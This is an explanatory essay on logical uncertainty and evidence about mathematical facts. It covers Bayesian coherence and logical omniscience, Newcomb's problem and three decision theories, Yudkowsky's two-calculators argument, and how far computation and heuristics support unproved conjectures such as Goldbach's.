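# Evidence about mathematical facts in decision theory: logical uncertainty and "Platonic" evidence

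## Why is uncertainty about mathematics a problem for probability theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Its standard tool is probability, and its standard examples are physical, such as how a coin landed or whether it will rain tomorrow. But people are also unsure of mathematical facts, and they bet on them and plan around them. This is usually called logical uncertainty, where a reasoner has the definitions and rules that settle a question but has not worked out the answer. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a reasoner can handle it in the same way as uncertainty about a coin.

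Somebody who has never computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi has no reason to think it is even rather than odd, and would probably accept a bet at even odds. The known digits make those odds look sensible, since 499,748 of the first million decimals are even, just under half, according to the University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places*. But the digit is 8. Numberworld's *Pi*, a page of results from large computations, gives the ten decimals that end at the 10,000th as 5256375678, and OEIS's *10^n-th decimal digit of Pi* has the same final digit. (This counts from the first digit after the point. Counting the leading 3 as well would make the 10,000th digit a 7.) The digit was 8 before anybody computed it, and no course of events could have made it odd.

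### Credence, coherence and conditioning

Bayesian epistemology, the most widely used formal account of rational belief, represents degrees of belief as numbers from 0 to 1, called credences. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

Credences are coherent if they behave like probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) spells this out in three axioms for a function p:

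- p(A) lies between 0 and 1 for every proposition A.
- p(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence that is true by logic alone.
- p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) if A and B are logically incompatible.

The best-known argument for coherence uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which add up to more than 1. If she bets according to her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true and $30 for one that pays $100 if A is false. She spends $105 and gets back $100 either way.

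Coherence concerns credences at one time. The standard rule for changing them over time is conditioning. After learning E, and nothing else, a reasoner replaces p(A) with p(A given E), defined as p(A and E) / p(E). She rules out every possibility that conflicts with E and scales up the probabilities of the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. For example, someone who hears that a fair die came up even rules out 1, 3 and 5 and raises her credence in each of 2, 4 and 6 to 1/3, so her credence in a roll above 3 goes from 1/2 to 2/3.

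### Why a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of the digit

For dice all this works well. For pi it leaves no room for doubt, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose A and B are logically equivalent. Then "A or not-B" is a tautology, and A and not-B cannot both be true, so the probability axioms give p(A) + p(not-B) = 1. They also give p(B) + p(not-B) = 1. So p(A) = p(B), however long it would take anyone to notice the equivalence.

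Next, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. B is equivalent to "A, or B without A", and those two options exclude each other. So p(B) = p(A) + p(B and not-A), which cannot be less than p(A).

Let T consist of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi used to calculate the 10,000th decimal. T implies "the digit is even", although that sentence is not a tautology in the narrow sense. Anyone with credence 1 in T must therefore have credence 1 in "the digit is even" and 0 in "the digit is odd". Our bettor presumably has no doubts about arithmetic, so her 50-50 odds are incoherent.

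*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since a conditional with a true second half is true. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The probability axioms therefore require logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth.

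A logically omniscient reasoner also cannot learn anything by thinking. Conditioning takes credence away only from possibilities that the evidence excludes, and a coherent reasoner has already excluded every possibility that a correct calculation would exclude. If E is the result of such a calculation, then p(E) = 1, and so p(A given E) = p(A) for every A. By this standard, someone who computes decimals of pi and arrives at an 8 has learned nothing.

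If the bettor keeps her 0.5, she is open to a Dutch book. A bookie who has looked up the digit and found it even can sell her, for $50, a ticket worth $100 if the digit is odd, and she loses $50 in every logically possible outcome. This seems no more her fault than losing to a bookie who had peeked at a coin, but under the classical argument only the digit bet counts as a sure loss, because the coin bet has a possible outcome in which she wins. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so a reasoner must be omniscient to be safe from every such book.

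The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* illustrates another, stranger problem with the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A person who doesn't know the digit might assign credence 0.5 to its being odd and 0.5 to its being even. One of these claims contradicts the facts of arithmetic, and a contradiction implies everything, including "I will win $1 billion". A consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so her credence in winning must be at least 0.5, and $500 million seems a fair price for the bet. Nobody would actually pay that, because she would need to know which claim is false to derive the win from it, and she doesn't. But the axioms of probability don't take into account what a reasoner can derive.

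An obvious repair is to make the inequality apply only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking was among those who proposed a version of this. It removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open which credences to have before the proof is found. Some of those credences are clearly better than others. For a distant digit that nobody has a quick way to guess, a good credence that it is a 7 is about 10%, not 90%. With their method, logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues try to derive such credences from a weaker ban on Dutch books.

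### Empirical, indexical and logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty differs from empirical and indexical uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is about which possible world is the actual one. If a coin is hidden under a cup, for example, everything an onlooker knows is consistent with both heads and tails. Indexical uncertainty is about where or when one is in the world. A passenger who wakes on a night train with an accurate timetable but no watch may know where the train will be at every minute and still not know which station is outside the window.

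MIRI's *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, illustrates logical uncertainty with a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. For example, one could write a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, among all proofs of fewer than a googol symbols. A competent programmer would understand every line and still be unable to predict whether the search succeeds.

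These kinds of uncertainty differ in what would resolve them. The onlooker has to lift the cup and the passenger has to find a clock, but the programmer only has to think more, without observing anything else. Standard probability theory describes reasoners like Alexei, an imagined video-game player in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) who can hold the entire game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical matter, but for any given deterministic game he always knows which inputs lead to which outputs.

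The coin differs from the digit because we can describe, without contradiction, a world in which the coin landed tails. No consistent description exists of a world in which the 10,000th decimal of pi is odd, and the standard theory can spread credence only over worlds with consistent descriptions. The digit was bound to be 8, but that doesn't set it apart from the coin, which may also have been bound to land heads given the exact movement of the hand and the air, as the Alignment Forum entry points out.

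In practice, logical and empirical uncertainty often occur together. Someone who reads an 8 off a screen may be unsure both what the digit is and whether the software works. Soares and Fallenstein hold that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

### Why ignoring the problem fails

One response is to keep logical omniscience as an ideal, which some philosophers defend as a requirement on ideally rational agents, and to treat doubt about logical facts as a human shortcoming. But these doubts often look perfectly rational. Suppose a logic student who has just learned about truth tables checks whether a formula is a tautology. She is unsure at first, and grows more confident as she writes a T in each of the four rows. It is hard to see what she has done wrong at any stage, and a theory on which she should have been certain from the start doesn't help her with the rows she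 still has to fill in.

Thinking also takes time and resources. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised this as a problem for his own theory. In the passage that opens Hacking's paper on the problem, Savage observes that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Computing pi to 62.8 trillion decimals took 108 days, in a computation that Numberworld lists for August 2021. At that pace, reaching the googolth decimal would take more than 10^88 days.

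A finite calculation settles the 10,000th digit of pi, so a faster computer would help with it, but no computer could be certain of every logical truth. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. Whether a given program halts is a logical fact, so if a program had credence 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every logical falsehood, its credences would show which programs halt, and Turing's theorem rules that out. Nor can a reasoner rely on waiting for a proof. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical sentences that it neither proves nor refutes.

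An agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces a further obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant stress that such an agent is smaller than its environment and cannot hold a complete model of it. Conditioning requires an agent to start with a full list of possible worlds, each worked out in detail, and cross some off, which this agent cannot do.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

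These problems with belief also affect choice, and explaining how requires the main theories of how beliefs should guide action. The standard case for distinguishing these theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. Omega, a reliable and truthful predictor, offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. Omega has already made the prediction and left. The agent knows all this and that such predictions are correct 99% of the time.

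**Causal decision theory** ranks actions by what they would cause. A causal agent takes both boxes because nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box holds.

**Evidential decision theory** ranks each action by how good the outcome is expected to be given that the agent takes it. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that the agent takes only the opaque box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that it takes both, so an evidential agent takes only the opaque box.

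**Updateless decision theory**, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks policies, or rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior (the credences it had before observing anything) and follows it whatever it then observes. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because Omega fills that box only for agents with that policy.

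Evidential and updateless agents choose differently in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent that sees the million has already updated on its being there, so it takes both boxes. Omega can predict this, so such an agent will usually find the large box empty. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000 and usually gets the million. Neither this version nor the standard one persuades defenders of causal decision theory, who think that Omega is rewarding irrationality and that the agents who got rich were still wrong to leave the $1,000.

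Newcomb's problem already involves logical uncertainty. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent's program. Then the contents of the opaque box depend on what that program outputs, which is a logical fact the agent does not know while deliberating.

This raises two separate questions, one about belief and one about decisions. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.5 to the 10,000th digit being even, then computes it and gets 8. The first question is how her credence should change, and by what rule, since conditioning over consistent worlds cannot move it from 0.5. The same question arises for proofs, partial calculations and weaker signs that a conjecture is true. The second question is whether her decisions should use the new credence. Causal and evidential agents act on whatever they currently believe. An updateless agent does not let its observation of a coin change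 its policy, and it is far from clear whether it should treat the results of its own arithmetic the same way. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems of decision theory. She could know exactly how confident to be that the digit is even and still not know what to do if Omega had staked money on it before she computed it.

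## What counts as evidence about a mathematical fact, and what should it be called?

Someone can learn that the 10,000th decimal of pi is 8 by calculating it or by looking it up, and either way it seems natural to say that they found evidence. But one popular definition of evidence appears to rule this out, because it requires a causal link to the thing one wants to know about, and digits of pi don't cause anything.

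In *What is Evidence?* (2007), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event connected by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know. For example, light bounces off an untied shoelace and enters the eye, and the brain turns the resulting nerve signals into a picture of an untied shoelace. The chain must also produce a different result when the facts are different. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers doesn't help identify them if it also beeps at losing numbers.

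Yudkowsky also gives a more technical version, in which the event and the target must have mutual information relative to the reasoner's current uncertainty about both. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

One reader asked why he didn't define E as evidence for X if learning E changes the probability of X. Another answered that this definition leaves out how a physical thing, such as a camera or a brain, comes to carry evidence. The two approaches can also disagree. Suppose two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down, and Omega will put a monument on the moon only if they are the same colour. The colour of the right-hand card affects what Omega does, but someone who turns that card over and sees red should still give the monument a probability of 25/51, the same as before. The reverse seems to happen with arithmetic, where a calculation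 changes the credence although the number had no effect on anything.

Paul Benacerraf raised a version of this difficulty in the philosophy of mathematics in 1973. He argued that if mathematics is about abstract objects, and knowledge requires a causal connection to what is known, then mathematical knowledge looks impossible.

### Being convinced that 2 + 2 = 3

Cihan Baran, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, replied that he could not conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, and that perhaps for this reason he believed it unconditionally. In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007), Yudkowsky agrees that no situation would make it false, but argues that a fact can be unconditional without anyone's belief in it being unconditional. He says he can easily imagine a situation that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. He puts two earplugs down next to two others and finds three on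 the table, although none has disappeared. He gets three again when he pictures the sum in his head, and when he checks it on his pocket calculator and Google. He would be very confused, and would suspect that a neurological fault or a hypnotist had altered his memory of sums. But he would conclude that 2 + 2 = 3, on the same mixture of observation, visualisation and social agreement that now convinces him that 2 + 2 = 4.

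Some readers objected that a person who says "2 + 2 = 3" is no longer talking about the integers. Others pointed to formal arithmetic, where the sum follows from two rules for addition: x + 0 = x, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. Since 2 is the successor of the successor of 0, applying the second rule twice and the first rule once turns 2 + 2 into the successor of the successor of 2, which is 4. On this view, anyone who gets 3 has made a mistake in reasoning rather than been misled by evidence.

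This seems right about 2 + 2, where the derivation is so short that it is hard to imagine making a mistake, but it is less convincing for longer calculations. A bookkeeper who multiplies 678 by 987 and gets 669,168 instead of 669,186 has swapped two digits, and nobody would say that he is talking about something else. If three colleagues and a calculator agreed with him, he would be reasonable to believe the wrong answer.

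The earplugs are probably the weakest part of Yudkowsky's example. When two drops of water and two more run together into one, we learn something about water and don't change our beliefs about addition. The example is persuasive mainly because many sources agree. It shows that beliefs about arithmetic have causes and can respond to them, but not that the arithmetical fact is one of those causes.

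### Two calculators

Yudkowsky returned to the question while developing timeless decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each set to multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They are too far apart for either to signal the other in time. An inspector has checked both machines transistor by transistor and trusts them completely, but she hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source then tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

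She would presumably give each answer a credence of 0.5. She might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, and $1 for one that pays $10 if the Neptunian screen shows 669,168. But exactly one of these will happen, so she wouldn't pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both do, and she should happily pay $2 for one that pays $2.10 if either does.

Distant events are often correlated, usually because they share a cause. In a companion example, Yudkowsky imagines sealing the same unknown number, from 1 to 6, in two envelopes and sending one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. An assistant in each place adds the number to the roll of a local die. The two sums are correlated because both depend on the number in the envelopes. Someone who already knows that number learns nothing more about the Neptunian sum from hearing the Mongolian one. In the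 usual terminology, the number "screens off" one sum from the other.

The inspector already knows everything about the state in which the calculators left the factory, their obvious shared cause, and she still expects the screens to match. If physical causes were all that mattered, her two credences of 0.5 would be independent. She would then have to give a probability of 0.25 to the screen in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, yet she refused to pay 10 cents for a ticket on that outcome.

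Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node to the causal diagram for what he calls the "Platonic output" of 678 × 987, with an arrow from it to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, so the inspector has to infer its value from a physical process that she thinks tracks it. Yudkowsky counts working out the product on paper or in her head as such a process. A logically omniscient inspector would not need the node, because she would know what both screens would show as soon as she saw the wiring.

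Yudkowsky says only that our uncertainty about a computation behaves in a "causelike" way, in that the same rules of dependence and screening off apply to it. He warns against reading the arrows from the product to the displays as causal, which would bring arithmetic under the causal definition.

Yudkowsky's requirement that evidence come out differently for different states of the target is still a problem, because a product has only one possible state. One solution is to count the states that are possible as far as the reasoner knows, as his technical definition does. If the inspector's credences are 50-50 and she thinks a calculator is right 99% of the time, its display gives her about 0.92 of the 1 bit she is missing. But she must then give some credence to what he calls, borrowing a phrase, "impossible possible worlds", and the standard axioms forbid that.

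Another way to explain why a calculator's display is evidence is to consider what it shows for other calculations. A broken calculator that always shows 669,186 is right about 678 × 987, but its display is no evidence of the answer, just as the lottery machine's beep is no evidence when it beeps at everything. A working calculator shows something else when different keys are pressed, and that difference is entirely causal. This is probably closer to why people trust calculators. It explains why the display is worth believing, but not which credences a reasoner should have before seeing it.

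### Is thinking a source of evidence?

In the examples so far, people get their evidence by reading a screen. Whether someone who does the sum in her head also gains evidence depends partly on what evidence is, and philosophers have never agreed on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) lists several candidates. W. V. Quine identified evidence with the stimulation of the senses, which would include seeing a calculator's display but not doing mental arithmetic. For Timothy Williamson, a person's evidence is everything she knows, including any sum she has worked out and now knows. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman count only current mental states, which would presumably include the experience of checking each step.

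These accounts mostly agree that evidence is whatever makes a belief more or less justified. By that standard, thinking can matter a great deal, even in science. The encyclopedia gives the example of the claim that God designed living things to suit their surroundings. Many people think Darwin's alternative made this claim less justified just by being available, before anyone had a reason to prefer it. If so, and if justification depends only on evidence, the list of hypotheses a person has thought of must be part of her evidence.

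Evidence from calculation can also fail in the same ways as other evidence. The encyclopedia distinguishes an undercutting defeater, which breaks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion, from a rebutting defeater, which directly supports the opposite conclusion. The inspector would have an undercutting defeater for the Mongolian calculator's answer after learning that its display is faulty, and a rebutting defeater after seeing a third calculator show 669,168.

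### The search for a name

In 2020 a user of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays, asked what to call "theoretical evidence". The user's main example was a hypothetical in which trials suggested only a 20% chance that face masks work against COVID. We would still know from physics and biology that infected people breathe out particles carrying the virus, that somebody two feet away will inhale them, and that inhaling enough of them causes disease. The user thought this knowledge should raise the estimate, perhaps to 75%. Another suggested name was "gears-level evidence", after the idea of knowing how the gears turn.

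The example isn't purely mathematical, since the physics could be wrong. But one reaches the conclusion by working out the consequences of what one already believes, as when computing a digit of pi. The answers differed on how to classify that.

**Deduction.** Observations support a theory, and the theory implies a prediction. The prediction only feels like new evidence because we aren't logically omniscient. This account correctly traces the prediction's support back to the observations behind the theory, but it gives little guidance on how confident to be before the deduction is finished.

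Someone who has learned that A = B and B = C can work out that A = C. The result feels like news because working it out takes time, but the answer held that it should not lead to a Bayesian update. This rule guards against counting the same observations twice. But taken strictly, it brings back the assumption of logical omniscience, since it would also forbid the inspector to change her mind when she finishes the multiplication.

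One proposal is to treat the physics as a prior, so that it sets the starting credence and the trials then change it. The order makes no difference to a perfect Bayesian, but a person who applies the physics last can talk herself back up to 75% however many trials come out against masks. Starting with the physics is good practical advice, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner should respond when she only thinks of the physics after reading the trials.

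"Logical induction" refers to a person improving her beliefs by thinking longer, as when she estimates whether a proposed theorem is true. This term comes closest to describing what happens, but it names a method rather than the thing that changes her credences.

The harshest answers said that theoretical reasoning is not evidence at all, because evidence goes from the world into our picture of it, and using the picture to overrule the data is rationalisation. One compared this to baseball scouts trusting their judgement over statistics. The worry about motivated reasoning is fair, but the objection goes too far as a claim about all theoretical reasoning because, as another user replied, people built the theory from observations in the first place. The same user also warned of circularity, where two theories based on the same data seem to confirm each other until both look certain.

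Most of the disagreement goes away if we separate learning something new about the world from learning what our beliefs imply. The phrase "Platonic evidence" covers both. A pure calculation involves only the second kind of learning, and whether we call its result "evidence" matters less than which rule we should use to change our credences in response.

### Logical, observational, acausal and Platonic

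Four adjectives turn up in discussions of such evidence, and they describe different things. Suppose the inspector reads 669,186 off the Mongolian screen.

Someone who reads on a display that 678 × 987 = 669,186 has evidence that is both logical and observational. "Logical" describes the fact she learns, and "observational" describes how she learns it. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the debates about updateless decision theory, contrasts "logical knowledge" with "observational knowledge" in a thought experiment about a calculator and a test paper. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because someone who does the multiplication in her head relies on her brain, a physical device that could also malfunction.

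"Acausal" describes the relation between the two screens. She can learn from the Mongolian display what the Neptunian one shows, although neither affects the other and their shared physical history does not fully explain the match. Some papers keep causal language for such relations. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* refers to the "logical-causal descendants" of a computation, which in Newcomb's problem include both the agent's choice and Omega's earlier decision about the box. *Operationalizing FDT* discusses functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. It uses the term "logical causality" and calls a diagram of such links a "logicausal graph". One of its proposals is to define the links by the information that heuristic arguments about different facts share. This is meant to give a graph that exists even for someone who already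 knows all the facts, whereas Yudkowsky's mutual information disappears once the reasoner has no uncertainty.

"Platonic" describes the abstract computation, as opposed to its physical runs, such as those in Mongolia and on Neptune. Yudkowsky applies the word to the output of a computation. He uses "computation" to mean something fully specified, such as 678 × 987, whereas multiplication in general is an algorithm, with different outputs for different inputs. "Platonic evidence" is not a standard term. It would most naturally mean evidence about the output of an abstract computation, whichever physical run the evidence came from. "Evidence about a logical fact" is a plainer name for the same thing.

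The word also suggests an unnecessary commitment to Platonism, the view that numbers exist independently of minds, outside space and time. Yudkowsky says explicitly that including his node in a diagram does not imply this view. He points out that a diagram can include a node for a calculator, although fundamental physics has no such object, and that what matters is whether the diagram gives good predictions. Somebody who thinks that numbers are useful fictions has as much reason as a Platonist to refuse the 10-cent ticket, because any machine that multiplies correctly will show the same digits.

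People also disagree about whether an agent is an abstract computation or a physical thing. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, but one can accept the two-calculators argument without accepting this recommendation.

### Statements and structures

Nesov has raised a different objection, about values. Some advocates of updateless decision theory treat an agent's prior partly as a measure of how much it cares about each possible world. One suggestion was to extend this to mathematics by giving the agent a "logical prior" that records how much its creator cared about each mathematical statement being true.

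Nesov calls this a type error. A statement describes mathematical structures and is part of the agent's map, while an agent can care only about what the map describes. Caring about the physical world might generalise to caring about abstract structures, but it doesn't generalise to caring about sentences, even if one needs sentences to specify the structures.

"678 × 987 = 669,186" and "669,186 divided by 987 is 678" describe the same arithmetic, so an agent that cared about each statement separately, rather than about the structure they describe, would count the same thing twice. False statements raise a harder problem because no structure fits them. The 10,000th decimal of pi is even, so an agent that cares only about structures has nothing to care about in the case where it is odd. The agent can still assign a credence to the statement that it is odd, and Nesov's objection applies only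 to interpreting that credence as a degree of caring.

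## How strongly can calculations support a statement that nobody has proved?

A calculator can compute 678 × 987, but checking numbers one at a time can't prove a claim about every whole number. One such claim is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 8 = 3 + 5 and 100 = 3 + 97. Christian Goldbach raised it with Leonhard Euler in 1742, and nobody has proved or disproved it since. Euler replied that he considered it "a completely certain theorem", although he couldn't prove it (translation from *Goldbach A Curious Conjecture*, 2019).

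Timothy Gowers (2023), a Fields medalist, writes that mathematicians are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and quietly confident, but not quite certain, of the Riemann hypothesis. This confidence comes partly from checking cases and partly from heuristic arguments, which treat quantities with no known connection as if they were random and independent.

### Goldbach's conjecture

Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, reported that a computer search of every even number up to 4 × 10^18 found no exception. According to the project's log, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the search reached that limit in April 2012, and double-checking stopped after a tenth of the range. No case seems to have come close to failing. For each even number, the program looked for the smallest prime that could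 be added to another prime to give that number. A 19-digit number that needed a prime as large as 9,781 was unusual enough to get its own entry in the log.

The heuristic argument starts from the prime number theorem. About N / ln N of the numbers up to N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a number picked at random near N has a chance of roughly 1 / ln N of being prime. To write an even number n as a sum of two primes, we need a p no larger than n/2 for which p and n − p are both prime. If p and n − p are prime independently of each other, each of the n/2 candidates has a chance of about 1 / (ln n)² of working, and we should expect about n / (2(ln n)²) ways to write n. This is about 10 for n = 1,000, about 2,600 for a million and about 10^15 for 4 × 10^18. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, gives an estimate of the same order and points out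 that it grows with n.

A counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture would be an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If the pairs of numbers that add up to a given even number are independent of each other in whether both members are prime, the chance that the number is a counterexample is about e^(−w), where w is the expected number of pairs made up of two primes. Stuart Armstrong derives the same formula slightly differently in *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* (2020). Assuming that the conjecture holds up to 1,000, he gets a probability of 0.9961 that it holds for every larger even number.

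This means we should expect about 0.004 counterexamples above 1,000. The same formula gives about 5 × 10^-24 above 10,000. Above 4 × 10^18, where the computer search stopped, it gives a number with more than 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

That number is not a reasonable credence, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger. One of Armstrong's readers applied the formula starting from the smallest numbers and got a probability of around 10^-15 that the conjecture is true, even though it holds in all the small cases. The result was so low because the prime number theorem is a poor approximation for small numbers.

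Odd numbers are a more serious problem. The formula doesn't require n to be even, and for n = 1,000,001 it gives a chance of less than 10^-1,100 that no two primes add up to n. Yet no two primes do, because two odd primes have an even sum, so one of the primes would have to be 2 and the other 999,999, which is divisible by 3.

Armstrong calls parity an "obstruction" and reads Goldbach's conjecture as the claim that there are no others, so that sums of two primes behave like sums of two terms from a typical sequence that thins out at the same rate. On this reading, the two kinds of support depend on each other. Exceptions beyond the checked range are extremely improbable if there is no hidden obstruction, and the checked cases are much of the reason to think none exists, because an obstruction like parity would probably have shown up among the small numbers.

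### Fermat's last theorem and Euler's conjecture

We can test this kind of argument on problems that mathematicians have since solved. Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is greater than 2. For given z and n, there are about z² choices of x and y, and the sums x^n + y^n fall below 2z^n. So the chance that one of them equals z^n is about 1 / (2z^(n−2)). Summing this over every z from 2 and every n from 4 gives 1/2, almost all of it from small z. Ruling out every z up to 1,000 leaves only 1/2,000. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published a heuristic argument for the theorem in 1971, as Eric Neyman notes in his thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

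For cubes the method gives the wrong answer. The chance for each z is 1 / (2z). These chances add up to infinity, so we should expect infinitely many solutions, but there are none.

Euler conjectured more generally that at least n nth powers must be added to get another nth power. Armstrong's calculation is evidence against this conjecture, because the expected number of exceptions is again infinite. Exceptions exist for fourth and fifth powers, such as 95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

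A heuristic argument can also be right for the wrong reason. Armstrong described Wiles as showing that nothing unexpected prevented a likely outcome. A reader objected that Wiles had instead proved a very rigid structural fact about elliptic curves, and gave x^4 + y^4 = −z^4 as a simpler example. The same counting makes solutions to this equation look unlikely, but the actual reason there are none except x = y = z = 0 is that fourth powers are never negative. Armstrong replied that Wiles had found structure in one area and thereby shown its absence in another.

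### Patterns that held for a long time and then failed

Checked cases have misled mathematicians too. In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number, including repeats, so that 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n had an odd number of prime factors, and he conjectured that this always holds. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, the philosopher Alan Baker (2024) describes how the conjecture was disproved. In 1958 Haselgrove proved that the pattern fails somewhere below e^832, a number with more than 360 digits. Lehman found a failure at 906,180,359 two years later, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the first one is at 906,150,257.

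Another pattern involves the logarithmic integral, li(x), which is the area under the curve 1 / ln t from 2 to x. It is a close estimate of the number of primes up to x, and it was slightly too high in every case anyone had checked. J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that it is too low for some x. Paseau gives about 1.4 × 10^316 as an upper limit for where this first happens, which is far beyond any direct count of primes.

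Mertens' conjecture is similar to Pólya's, but leaves out numbers that are divisible by a square greater than 1. It is the claim that, among the remaining numbers up to n, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but their proof doesn't give a specific n for which it fails.

These failures cast less doubt on Goldbach's conjecture than they seem to. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether each number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Over a long enough series of tosses, the lead switches repeatedly between heads and tails, and the gap eventually exceeds √n. So on this model, Pólya's and Mertens' conjectures should both eventually fail, however long they hold at first. But for Goldbach's conjecture, the expected number of exceptions beyond the checked range shrinks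 almost to zero as that range grows.

But this is partly hindsight. Baker also reports a heuristic argument for Pólya's conjecture. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd count should stay ahead. Someone who knew only this argument and the first 1,500 cases would have had both kinds of support for a false statement.

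### Are the checked cases a biased sample?

Baker (2007) argued in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* that checked cases alone give no support to a general claim about numbers. He called a number "minute" if we could write it in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents. Every case anyone will ever check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. Size also affects how numbers behave, since primes and squares, for example, get rarer as numbers get larger. The checked cases are therefore a biased sample, and more computing can't fix that. Gottlob Frege had similarly observed in 1884 that position in the number series makes a difference in a way that position in space does not.

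Sean Walsh and Dan Waxman replied that scientific samples are biased too, because everything we observe is close to us in space and time, yet we still trust induction in science. Baker answers that we have no particular reason to think closeness to us changes how physical things behave, but we know that size changes how numbers behave. That seems a fair answer, and Paseau also doesn't think Walsh and Waxman's reply settles the matter.

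Paseau's own argument is more mathematical. Suppose a person gives some credence above 0 to a claim about all numbers. That credence is the product of infinitely many others: her credence that the first number conforms, that the second conforms if the first does, and so on. Such a product can stay above 0 only if its factors approach 1. So if she is unsure about an early number, she must almost always be more confident about nearly all the later ones, where each credence assumes that the preceding numbers conform.

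For example, suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in the claim, and would raise it only to 0.701 if she checked every "small" number. If we divide the remaining numbers into blocks of the same length, at most 248 of these infinitely many blocks can be more doubtful to her than the first. This is hard to reconcile with the view that small numbers are an especially weak test. A sceptic could still hold that any single block is unrepresentative, and Paseau thinks this is the version of the view worth defending.

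His argument does not assume logical omniscience. He defends this by arguing that people can clearly bet on whether a given large number is the sum of two primes.

Baker still thinks that the sample is biased, but he now argues that the bias makes the evidence stronger. A thousand professional athletes are a biased sample of people, but they test a claimed limit on human strength better than a thousand people picked at random. Small numbers are a similarly hard test for a mathematical claim because they include so many extreme cases and unusual combinations. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and Goldbach's conjecture excludes it.

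Calculations support some claims better than others, as Baker acknowledges. Only three perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) are below 1,000, so checking that far gives little evidence about whether all perfect numbers are even. Larger numbers can usually be split into cubes in more ways, so it is unsurprising that the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in three different ways is as large as 87,539,319.

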